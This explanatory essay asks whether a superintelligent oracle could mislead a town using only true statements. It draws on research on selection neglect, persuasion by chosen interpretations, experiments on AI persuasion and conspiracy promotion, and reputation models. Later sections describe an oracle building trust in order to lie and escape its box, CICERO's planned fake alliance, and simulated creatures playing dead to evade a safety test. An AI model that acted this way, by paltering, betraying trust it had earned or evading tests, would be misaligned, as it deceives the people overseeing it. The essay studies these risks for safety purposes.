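A superintelligent persuader could find combinations like the two facts about the damp patch where no human advocate would think to look. It would only need a selection good enough to change the listener's decision, not the best one, and it could probably find one by exploiting patterns in the problem. If it instead had to try every selection, being a million times faster would let it handle only about twenty more facts in the same time, because each additional fact doubles the number of selections.

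Wojtowicz's result is about the worst case, and persuasion is much easier on many questions. In the earlier example of a hundred equally strong facts, the oracle can show only the ones that favour its claim. An adviser who wants to suggest a high average can likewise pick out the high measurements. People can do this without a computer, so the difficulty of the general problem offers little protection on questions such as the effects of a minimum wage, where each side has many separate studies to quote.

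If every selection of the available facts leaves the town at least 30% sure that the dam is unsafe, an oracle with more computing power can't truthfully lower that to 5%, though it might look for more facts. The extra power also doesn't help much against a listener who already assumes that the oracle will find the most favourable selection.

### Numbers that people don't see

Few people seem to assume this. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for missing evidence when they know exactly how it came to be missing.

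A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants in a laboratory in Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side of 100 that the participant had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants couldn't begin until they had correctly answered questions about how this worked.

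In one round, people who followed their first number ended up looking at 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so on average they would be 70. The correct estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

A comparison group of 38 people saw the same four numbers, with a 70 in place of each missing one. Their average estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to remember that numbers were missing averaged 119.4, almost halfway to the answer they would have reached by ignoring the missing numbers.

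Economists call this mistake selection neglect. Enke's averages suggest the same partial correction that other experiments have found, but most of his participants usually corrected fully or not at all. He scored each answer from 0 for a full correction to 1 for none, and 60% of participants most often gave answers at one of those two extremes. Among the approximately half of participants who answered consistently enough to have a stable method, the figure was 87%.

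Most participants could have done the arithmetic. When Enke asked them directly for the expected average of numbers that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% got it right. In another version, the computer picked the visible numbers at random, so participants had no bias to correct for and only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average about 100. They ignored the hidden numbers about as often as before, apparently because those numbers never came to mind.

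A reminder helped a good deal. Enke added one line to the screen and the instructions telling people to also pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see. The median score fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. This is encouraging, because a town could easily put a similar reminder beside every answer its oracle gives. But participants learned from the reminder that hidden numbers existed, and they knew how many there were and roughly what they would be. A town usually doesn't know whether its oracle has left anything out, how much it has left out, or roughly what the missing information would be.

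Harder sums made the neglect worse. Enke compared people who saw four 130s with people who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Every missing number was 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. The people with the awkward numbers took longer and still ignored the missing ones more, probably because adding up the visible numbers used up their attention. An oracle's answer might have the same effect unintentionally. If it gives a long, difficult technical account of the dam's foundations, readers who work hard to follow it may have less attention left for the wall, which it never mentions.

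Experience didn't help. Some participants did six rounds first and learned the true average after each pair, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. The earlier disclosure experiment left some hope that feedback would make people more suspicious. Enke's results suggest that knowing the right answer isn't enough, and that people may have to see the missing items themselves. Seeing other people's estimates might not help either. In an earlier series of similar experiments, most participants kept their own estimates after seeing those of two other people who had received the same selected numbers.

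In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results. The neglect did more harm when the other players were more sophisticated. One likely reason is that good investors turn down more bad projects, so the projects that go ahead make investing look safer than it is.

The limits that protect a perfect reasoner don't apply to someone who makes this mistake. In the earlier example of a hundred facts, a false claim has about forty in its favour. If the oracle shows ten of them, a listener who gives each its full weight multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times and goes from 50% to 98%. The oracle can do this almost every time. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the more extreme case of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips, it will land tails about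 a hundred times. A reporter whom everyone wrongly believes to be impartial can read out only those hundred flips and convince people that the coin nearly always lands tails.

### Supplying the interpretation

An oracle could also show the town everything and choose only what to say about it, as it did when it described the crack in the dam as ordinary settling. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their model, the adviser and the listener have the same data, and the listener starts with her own interpretation. She switches to the adviser's if, given her prior beliefs, it would have made the data more probable than hers would.

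Suppose an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor assumes that all the entrepreneur's companies have the same chance of success, and that before the first company, any chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the next company has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure and that only the last three companies count. This raises the figure to 80%.

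The investor compares how well the two stories fit. Under her own, the chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7%. Under the entrepreneur's, it is 8.3%, because a poor run and a good run are easier to explain separately. She adopts the entrepreneur's story. In this example, she has given up a true view for a false one by applying a test that looks sensible.

The test goes wrong because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. A change could have come after any of the first four companies, and he picked the best place. The investor could allow for this by asking how common such changes are. If she thought that one entrepreneur in ten goes through such a change, and that it is equally likely to come at any of the four points, she should raise her estimate only to about 61%.

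The requirement that a story fit the data limits what an adviser can achieve. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker who wants a client to invest in a fund. The client believes that 20% of funds are good, and will invest if he is at least 50% sure that this one is. The fund did well last year. The client thinks that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones do well in a given year, so he expected 35% of funds to do well (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25%). He is now 43% sure that the fund is good, which isn't enough for him to invest.

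The broker could claim that all good funds do well and no bad ones do. If the client accepted this, he would be certain that the fund is good. But only 20% of funds would then do well, so the story fits worse than his own and he rejects it. The broker does better by claiming that all good funds do well and that 18.75% of bad ones do too. Under this story 35% of funds do well, the same as under the client's own, and in the model the client settles a tie in the broker's favour. He becomes 57% sure that the fund is good, and buys.

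That is as far as any story about last year's results can take him. An acceptable story has to make the results at least 35% likely, and good funds can account for only 20 of those 35 points. In general,

highest belief the adviser can produce = prior ÷ probability of the data on the listener's own interpretation

If the client had thought that only 1% of funds were good and that the results were 35% likely, the broker couldn't have raised his belief that the fund was good to even 3%. Similarly, nobody could convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James by pointing to one made free throw, because free throws go in all the time and players like James are extremely rare.

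Surprising data give much weaker protection. If the fund's results had seemed only 10% likely to the client, the formula would give 200%, which is no limit. An adviser can therefore change beliefs most with events that people find hard to explain, and with long, irregular records such as share prices. Disclosing the full record can make this worse, because a longer record gives the adviser more points at which to claim that something changed. An adviser is also more persuasive in private, since a story that fits one person's beliefs may not fit another's. An oracle would have this advantage if it answered each resident in a separate conversation, but not if it had to publish a single answer for the whole town.

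In the model, listeners can judge an interpretation but can't think of new ones, and they don't allow for the adviser's bias or for its freedom to pick a story after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if biased advisers have to pass a stricter test of fit. The assumption that listeners can't invent rival stories seems harsh for a dispute between two engineers, but it could easily be true of people listening to a superintelligence.

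A town can partly protect itself by deciding how to interpret the evidence before the oracle reports it. Experimental economists have begun to register their hypotheses publicly before collecting data, which stops them from fitting a story to whatever they find. Before the oracle reports on the wall, the town's engineers could likewise write down what kind of crack would make them drain the reservoir. The oracle could still argue with their standard, but it would have to do so openly.

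### Refusing to follow the argument

A listener who can't correct for selection, and can't tell a good interpretation from one built to fit, might decide to ignore arguments on subjects she can't judge. Alexander, the blogger who found Velikovsky and Velikovsky's critics equally convincing, defends such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). The essay opens with a friend's complaint that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, by which the friend meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people to do this would be a terrible idea.

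The policy suits a limited listener because it takes little calculation. She only has to recognise the subjects on which a false argument would sound as good to her as a true one, without working out how the oracle selects its facts or finding the flaw in its reasoning. With a superintelligent arguer, there would be a great many such subjects.

Its drawback is that she rejects true advice along with false. Suppose an oracle gives a hospital a hundred surprising recommendations, each with an argument that the doctors can't assess. Ninety are right and would save one life each. Ten are wrong and would kill five people each. Following all of them would save 90 people and kill 50, so refusing them would be a mistake. If each wrong recommendation would kill twenty people instead, the hospital would be right to refuse, but 90 people whom the oracle could have saved would die. Reading the arguments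 more carefully wouldn't help, because the doctors can't tell the good ones from the bad.

The hospital can recover some of the loss by testing recommendations instead of judging the arguments for them. A small trial of a new drug dose may settle in a month what the doctors could never settle by reading. Testing works less well for advice about a once-in-a-century flood or the long-term effects of a law, because it would take too long or risk too much.

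An oracle that knew about the policy could also exploit it. If it wanted the doctors to ignore a true warning, it could give them a long and brilliant argument for the warning, which they would refuse to follow. The policy also depends on the doctors noticing that somebody is making an argument. Enke's participants had no argument to refuse, because they simply saw four true numbers on a screen and took the average.

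## How much AI systems change people's beliefs in experiments

Many of Enke's participants ignored the missing numbers even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Other researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to try to change people's minds, and have measured the results. These models are much weaker than a superintelligent oracle, but in these experiments they, like the oracle, can influence people only through text.

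### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested AI systems against their toughest human competition. The researchers recruited 6,923 people online for four experiments. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The discussion partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

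The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than that.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
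|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have said at any point. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

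The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with only about five claims per conversation.

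Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The fourth experiment measured what people did with real money. After talking with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. That is a lead of 14.7 pence for the AI. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives 10.8 pence, from an earlier version of the paper.)

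Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

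### Many claims, some of them wrong

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, also found that people respond to the sheer quantity of information. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers gave the models different strategies and compared each with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the plain instruction. Fitting the argument to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

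Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by finding their weak spots. But the models had only a short statement of the person's opinion and, in some versions, a few details such as age and party. By contrast, the oracle in the flood insurance example had information that its listener dreaded becoming dependent on others, and used it to choose its story.

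Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A listener who took into account that the system chose claims to support one side would be less swayed by them, since a system that can produce 25 claims for a policy could usually produce 25 against it.

The claims also became less accurate as the models used more of them. An automated check rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims might have made it more persuasive, or they might have been a by-product of producing so many claims.

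Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

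Opinions about policy are hard to call true or false, so these experiments can't show how easily an AI can make someone believe a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that are easier to check. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

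The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, and the difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

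One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

People didn't seem to hold the deception against the AI. In the first experiment, people who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the AI as more collaborative, than people who heard it argue against one. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be partly because everyone had picked a theory they found at least somewhat plausible, so an AI arguing for it was partly agreeing with them.

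The AI did produce very large changes of mind more often when it argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers revealed the AI's deception to the people who had heard the case for a theory, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who worried about aircraft trails ended at 10%. However, these corrections came immediately, from people who knew exactly what the AI had made up. It would be harder to correct an oracle that had misled a town with true statements, because there would be no false claims to rebut.

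### Keeping the AI to the truth

The third experiment comes closest to separating the effect of lying from that of selection. Costello and colleagues again used ordinary GPT-4o, but told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The 818 participants otherwise followed much the same procedure as before.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
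|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction to be accurate more than halved the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories, but reduced its ability to argue against them little or not at all. Simply telling an AI to be accurate can therefore make it better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods, which it otherwise is not.

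But the average of 4.6 points combines two very different kinds of conversation. In about 15% of them, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85% it did argue for the theory, and the averages imply that belief rose by nearly 8 points:

0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Costello and colleagues calculate that when the AI tried to persuade people, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. They attribute the overall drop largely to the refusals, but on these figures weaker persuasion accounts for at least as much of the drop.

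The 64% is probably the most relevant figure for an oracle that can't lie, but it is rough. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results. About 6% of the AI's claims were still false, so lies may account for a little of the remaining effect. GPT-4o also chose which conversations to drop out of. If it tended to give up on theories with hardly any true facts in their favour, the remaining conversations were about theories that were easier to defend honestly, and the figure is too high.

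It may also be too low, because the instruction asked for accuracy in general, including logical accuracy, and GPT-4o may have taken this as a request not to mislead. An oracle that avoided only false sentences could follow the instruction literally and still be much more aggressive in selecting facts that persuade.

Costello and colleagues say the AI seems to have "paltered", meaning it used true statements to create a false impression, as the oracle did when it cited the dam's old inspection. They infer this because the AI's claims were mostly accurate but the theories were mostly false. They didn't vary which facts the AI left out, so we don't know how much of the effect came from omission rather than emphasis or wording.

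The earlier experiments also suggest that being accurate doesn't make an AI much less persuasive. The most accurate quarter of conversations with ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them. But theories with more true material behind them may be easier to argue for, so this comparison doesn't rule out that accuracy makes a persuader less effective.

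In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims for them were false. xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82% false claims, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false claims. Of these three, the model with the lowest share of false claims raised belief the most, but the models differ in so many ways that the order may mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

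An oracle that was truthful in Evans and colleagues' sense would be much less able to spread falsehoods than one that could lie, but this evidence suggests it could still spread them.

### Order, emphasis and wording

GPT-4o was instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, but an AI adviser may slant the facts with much less encouragement. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) found this in *JANUS*, using 160 invented scenarios. In each, a model received six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and wrote a short summary for the person deciding. One version gave the model neutral instructions, while the other had it work for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment at a university. Neither version told it to mislead anyone.

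The twelve model set-ups rarely left facts out. Even in the most selective one, the goal tilted the choice of facts by the equivalent of only about one fact in every eleven summaries. The goal had more effect on the order and wording of facts. Depending on the model, the share of cases in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. The share of mentions worded to help the institution, minus the share worded to hurt it, rose by 15 to 30 points. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

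Models may still mislead by omission. The models tested could easily fit all six facts into a summary, but an oracle with thousands would have to leave some out. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, not whether it changed readers' beliefs.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each summary moved attitudes towards its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take somebody from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. Readers of opposing summaries therefore ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

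A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. People who trusted AI more also changed their attitudes more on several measures. The summary that stressed harms reduced support for related policies, while the one that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it. Xu and colleagues compared summaries with different emphases, but did not compare true summaries with false ones. Still, the experiment resembles everyday use of an adviser more than a debate does, because nobody argued with the participants and the summary was only one item on the page.

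Readers may not notice this kind of influence, and if they don't, they have little reason to ask what an AI summary left out. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products. The participants said they preferred the reviews, but often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

### An assistant that is always wrong

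In the conspiracy experiments, participants chose which belief the AI would address. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead assigned the AI an answer to argue for. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

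When nobody told participants whether their final answers were correct, an AI assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Being right gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. When participants got the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, and it persuaded them only 21% of the time.

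These are high rates for plain falsehoods, but persuasion was easy because Jones and colleagues picked questions that people found difficult and weren't sure about. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. A gatekeeper who has promised not to release an AI would have much more to lose by changing her mind than somebody with no firm view on a physics puzzle.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory of Bayesian persuasion to conversation, but it provides less evidence about people. Language models did roughly what the prosecutor does with the judge, except that instead of making a binding promise, the persuader described how likely it was to be honest in each situation. This often worked better than ordinary rhetoric, but the listeners were also language models. The only people involved were 25 AI researchers,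 who compared the messages for qualities such as persuasiveness and credibility. Nobody measured whether the messages changed the researchers' beliefs.

Listener models that knew the theory accepted 80% of the time when the persuader's message included the correct calculation, and 75% of the time when it included a calculation with no bearing on the decision. He and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit came from the air of authority that calculations give.

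### From an average to a particular person

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13 people in a hundred went from complete disbelief to complete belief while the other 87 didn't move. The difference matters if an oracle needs to convince one gatekeeper. In the first case, a gatekeeper who starts out 5% convinced ends up 18% convinced and doesn't let the oracle out. In the second, the oracle has about a one in eight chance of being let out.

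In the conspiracy experiments, when GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a theory, 7% of people moved at least 40 points toward believing it. A person who started at 55 would need a move of that size to become 95% sure. So an attempt by that model to make a particular undecided person nearly certain of a falsehood would fail more than nine times in ten. The newer models had larger average effects and might do better. Nobody in these experiments began by firmly rejecting the theory, so we can't tell from them how well an AI would persuade someone who did.

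Among people who initially opposed a policy proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. But a small change of opinion can move someone from mild opposition to mild support, and many people care much less about a policy proposal than about a belief that affects their job or safety.

If a thousand people can each do what an oracle wants, it may need to persuade only the easiest one. Costello and colleagues estimated how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory depended on whether the AI argued for or against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. Trust in AI was the best predictor of who would move. The gap also varied by theory, with 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3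 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

Reporting a changed belief in a survey is also easier than acting on it. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude had raised belief by 23 points, but the share of people ready to post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, and that rise could have been due to chance. When the AI argued against a theory, people became much less willing to spread it. The donation experiment measured a real act, but people gave at most £1, to a charity most people would think well of.

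### Daily advisers and later systems

Most participants in these experiments were paid to have a short conversation with an unfamiliar AI system. Someone who relied on an oracle every day could be easier or harder to mislead.

People who use an oracle every day could be easier to mislead because it can reinforce a belief before it fades. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. An adviser that people consulted every morning would have about thirty more chances to reinforce the belief in that time. People might also be more willing to believe an adviser that had already been useful to them, and they would lose more by giving it up.

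But she can also close the window, ask a colleague, or wait and see. The paid participants had less reason to check, since little depended on their answers. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others did, while people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. Frequent use might teach people where AI goes wrong, or frequent users might be harder to persuade anyway.

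These results are also hard to extrapolate to much more capable systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. They gained more by training a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. They also estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they tried would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

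These figures come from the methods of 2025, and better methods could raise them. There may be a psychological limit to how much anyone can change people's beliefs by talking, as some theories of communication hold, but the experiments haven't found one.

The results on speed suggest that a more persuasive system would have to choose better claims for each reader. Current models can already write faster than anyone can read, so a system a thousand times faster would not be more persuasive just by producing more text. None of these experiments tested a system that could search everything known about a subject for the few true statements most likely to mislead a particular person.

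## Whether a record of correct answers makes the next one credible

Most people in the persuasion experiments had no history with the AI they talked to. A town that had consulted the same oracle for ten years would have a long record to judge it by, and it seems sensible to trust an adviser that has never been wrong.

Suppose the oracle has answered a thousand of the town's questions, and the town has checked every answer and found no mistakes. This is excellent evidence that the oracle is competent. An oracle that got 1% of its answers wrong would get a thousand right in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts.

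The town learns much less about what the oracle wants. A strategic oracle answers correctly until a false answer serves its own aims. If none of the thousand questions gave it a reason to lie, it would have answered them all correctly, as an honest oracle would. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a town that started out thinking there was a 5% chance its oracle was strategic should still put the chance at 5%.

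The record also covers only the questions whose answers the town could check, and it shows whether those answers were true, not whether they left out anything important. An oracle that accurately described the dam's foundations but didn't mention the crack in the wall would still have a perfect score.

### One surprising claim

Now suppose the oracle announces that the dam will fail within a month unless the town gives it control of the floodgates. Before hearing this, the town thought such a failure only 1% likely. An honest oracle is always right, so it would say this only if it were true. A strategic oracle would say it regardless. If s is the probability that the oracle is strategic, then

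belief in the claim = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × s)

| Chance that the oracle is strategic, before the claim | Belief in the claim afterwards | Chance that the oracle is strategic, after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

If a town initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the oracle is strategic, it should end up only 17% sure that the dam will fail. It should also become much more suspicious of the oracle, because an honest oracle would very rarely have a reason to make this claim.

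The same 5% hardly matters for everyday advice. If the town had thought the claim 50% likely, hearing it from this oracle would raise that to 95%. But people would want a superintelligence partly for answers that nobody expected, and for those they would need to be much surer of its motives.

A longer record helps only if a strategic oracle would sometimes have been caught lying. Suppose it would have lied on 1% of the questions the town checked. After 400 correct answers, the chance that the oracle is strategic falls from 5% to just under 0.1%, and the town can believe the warning about the dam. If it would have lied on only one question in ten thousand, the town would need about 40,000 correct answers for the same drop. If it would never have lied on questions like these, the chance would stay at 5% however many it answered correctly.

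### Building trust and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. In these models, only actions can show that the adviser is reliable, so the adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes situations in which the adviser then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

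The order of the questions can determine whether a correct answer is evidence of honesty. Suppose a hostile oracle gains whatever the town loses. A lie about a footbridge would cost the town £1 million, and a lie about the dam would cost it £100 million. The town will discover any lie and never listen again. If the town asks about the footbridge first, a hostile oracle does better to tell the truth and save its lie for the dam. A correct answer about the footbridge is therefore no evidence that the oracle is honest. If the town asks about the dam first, a hostile oracle will lie at once. A correct answer would then show that the oracle was honest, but the town would have to risk losing £100 million to find out.

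More encouragingly, Sobel's theory also explains how people can keep up long arrangements without a binding contract. An adviser with bad aims may give good advice for decades if keeping people's trust is always worth more to it than the next lie. This works for a financial adviser who wants to keep a client, but less well for an oracle that wants to get out of its box, because after one successful lie it would have no further use for its reputation.

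Knowing when the relationship will end doesn't necessarily prevent this. If a listener were certain that her adviser was hostile, she would ignore its last answer. The adviser would then have no reason to protect its reputation on the answer before that, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied games with a fixed number of rounds and found that a small doubt about what a player wants is enough to make it worthwhile for that player to build a reputation. So if the listener thinks her adviser may be honest, a dishonest adviser has a reason to behave like an honest one.

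AI systems have already done something like this in games. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, describes CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance-making board game *Diplomacy*. CICERO planned in advance to form a fake alliance with a human player so that the player would leave themselves open to attack. The survey also describes a safety test that researchers used to remove simulated creatures that copied themselves too quickly. The creatures came to play dead during the test. They were nothing like superintelligent, so a system may quite easily behave well under test conditions without behaving well elsewhere.

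### When a good answer proves good intentions

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one helpful answer can establish that an oracle is friendly. A player opens two of many doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an oracle that knows what is behind every door suggests which one to open.

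Suppose there are a hundred doors, with £100 behind one and £10 behind another. A friendly oracle will name the £100 door first. A hostile oracle won't, because it would be giving away £100 for a chance to keep the player from winning £10. A player who finds £100 behind the first door the oracle names can therefore trust its second suggestion.

Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second. If the trap costs the player £1,000, a hostile oracle would give away £100 to earn enough trust to lead her to the trap. Finding the great prize no longer shows the oracle is friendly, because a hostile oracle could copy anything a friendly one did to win her trust. With these sums, she should follow the second suggestion only if she is at least 98% sure the oracle is friendly.

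A good answer is strong evidence of good motives only if a hostile adviser would lose more by giving it than it could gain from the resulting trust. Even a cure for cancer might not meet this condition, because an oracle that wanted control of a country might lose little by providing the cure and gain trust that would help it take control.

### Advice from an oracle that may want you to lose

The same paper proposes studying the problem with chess. At the start of a game, a player receives either a friendly oracle that tries to help her win or an "anti-aligned" one that tries to make her lose. Both play far better than she does. She knows the odds of getting each kind but not which she has, and the odds are bad enough that always obeying the oracle would be worse than always ignoring it.

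The hostile oracle has to suggest moves that look good to the player and turn out badly several moves later. If its suggestions are obviously bad, she will stop listening. If it gives good advice for too long, she may reach a position strong enough to win without it. The best move can look strange to a human, so the friendly oracle may have to suggest a weaker one that she will accept.

Miller and colleagues suggest training the player, her opponent and both oracles with the methods behind AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. Researchers could then measure how likely it must be that the oracle is friendly before the player starts to listen. To tell whether she listens, they would have her choose a move before hearing the advice, then let her keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested.

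Sometimes even advice from a probably hostile oracle is worth taking. If one of ten doors hides a prize and the player has no other clue, she should follow the oracle whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being friendly. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position faces much the same choice, so the researchers would have to separate such cases from those in which the player had some way to judge the advice.

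Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal wouldn't prepare anyone for an oracle that could get people to act against what they would ordinarily see as their own interests. They also worry that AI developers who outwitted a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a much more general one.

### The games people played

In 2023, members of LessWrong tried a similar game with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports on the first game, in which a player called Alex faced a computer with help from three stronger players. Alex knew that one of them was honest and two were lying, but not which was which.

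Alex won, but when asked afterwards which adviser had been honest, he gave a 70% probability to aphyer, one of the liars. A random guess would have given each adviser a one in three chance.

Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later, as a strategic adviser would. The computer opponent played so badly that the game ended before he had a good opportunity. He thought he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the game had lasted another 15 moves.

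At one point aphyer warned that a strong-looking queen move might get the queen trapped. He had made up the danger to win Alex's trust, but computer analysis later showed that it was real and that his warning had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game. Zane, the honest adviser, had supported the queen move. When Zane later suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position, everyone was too suspicious to accept.

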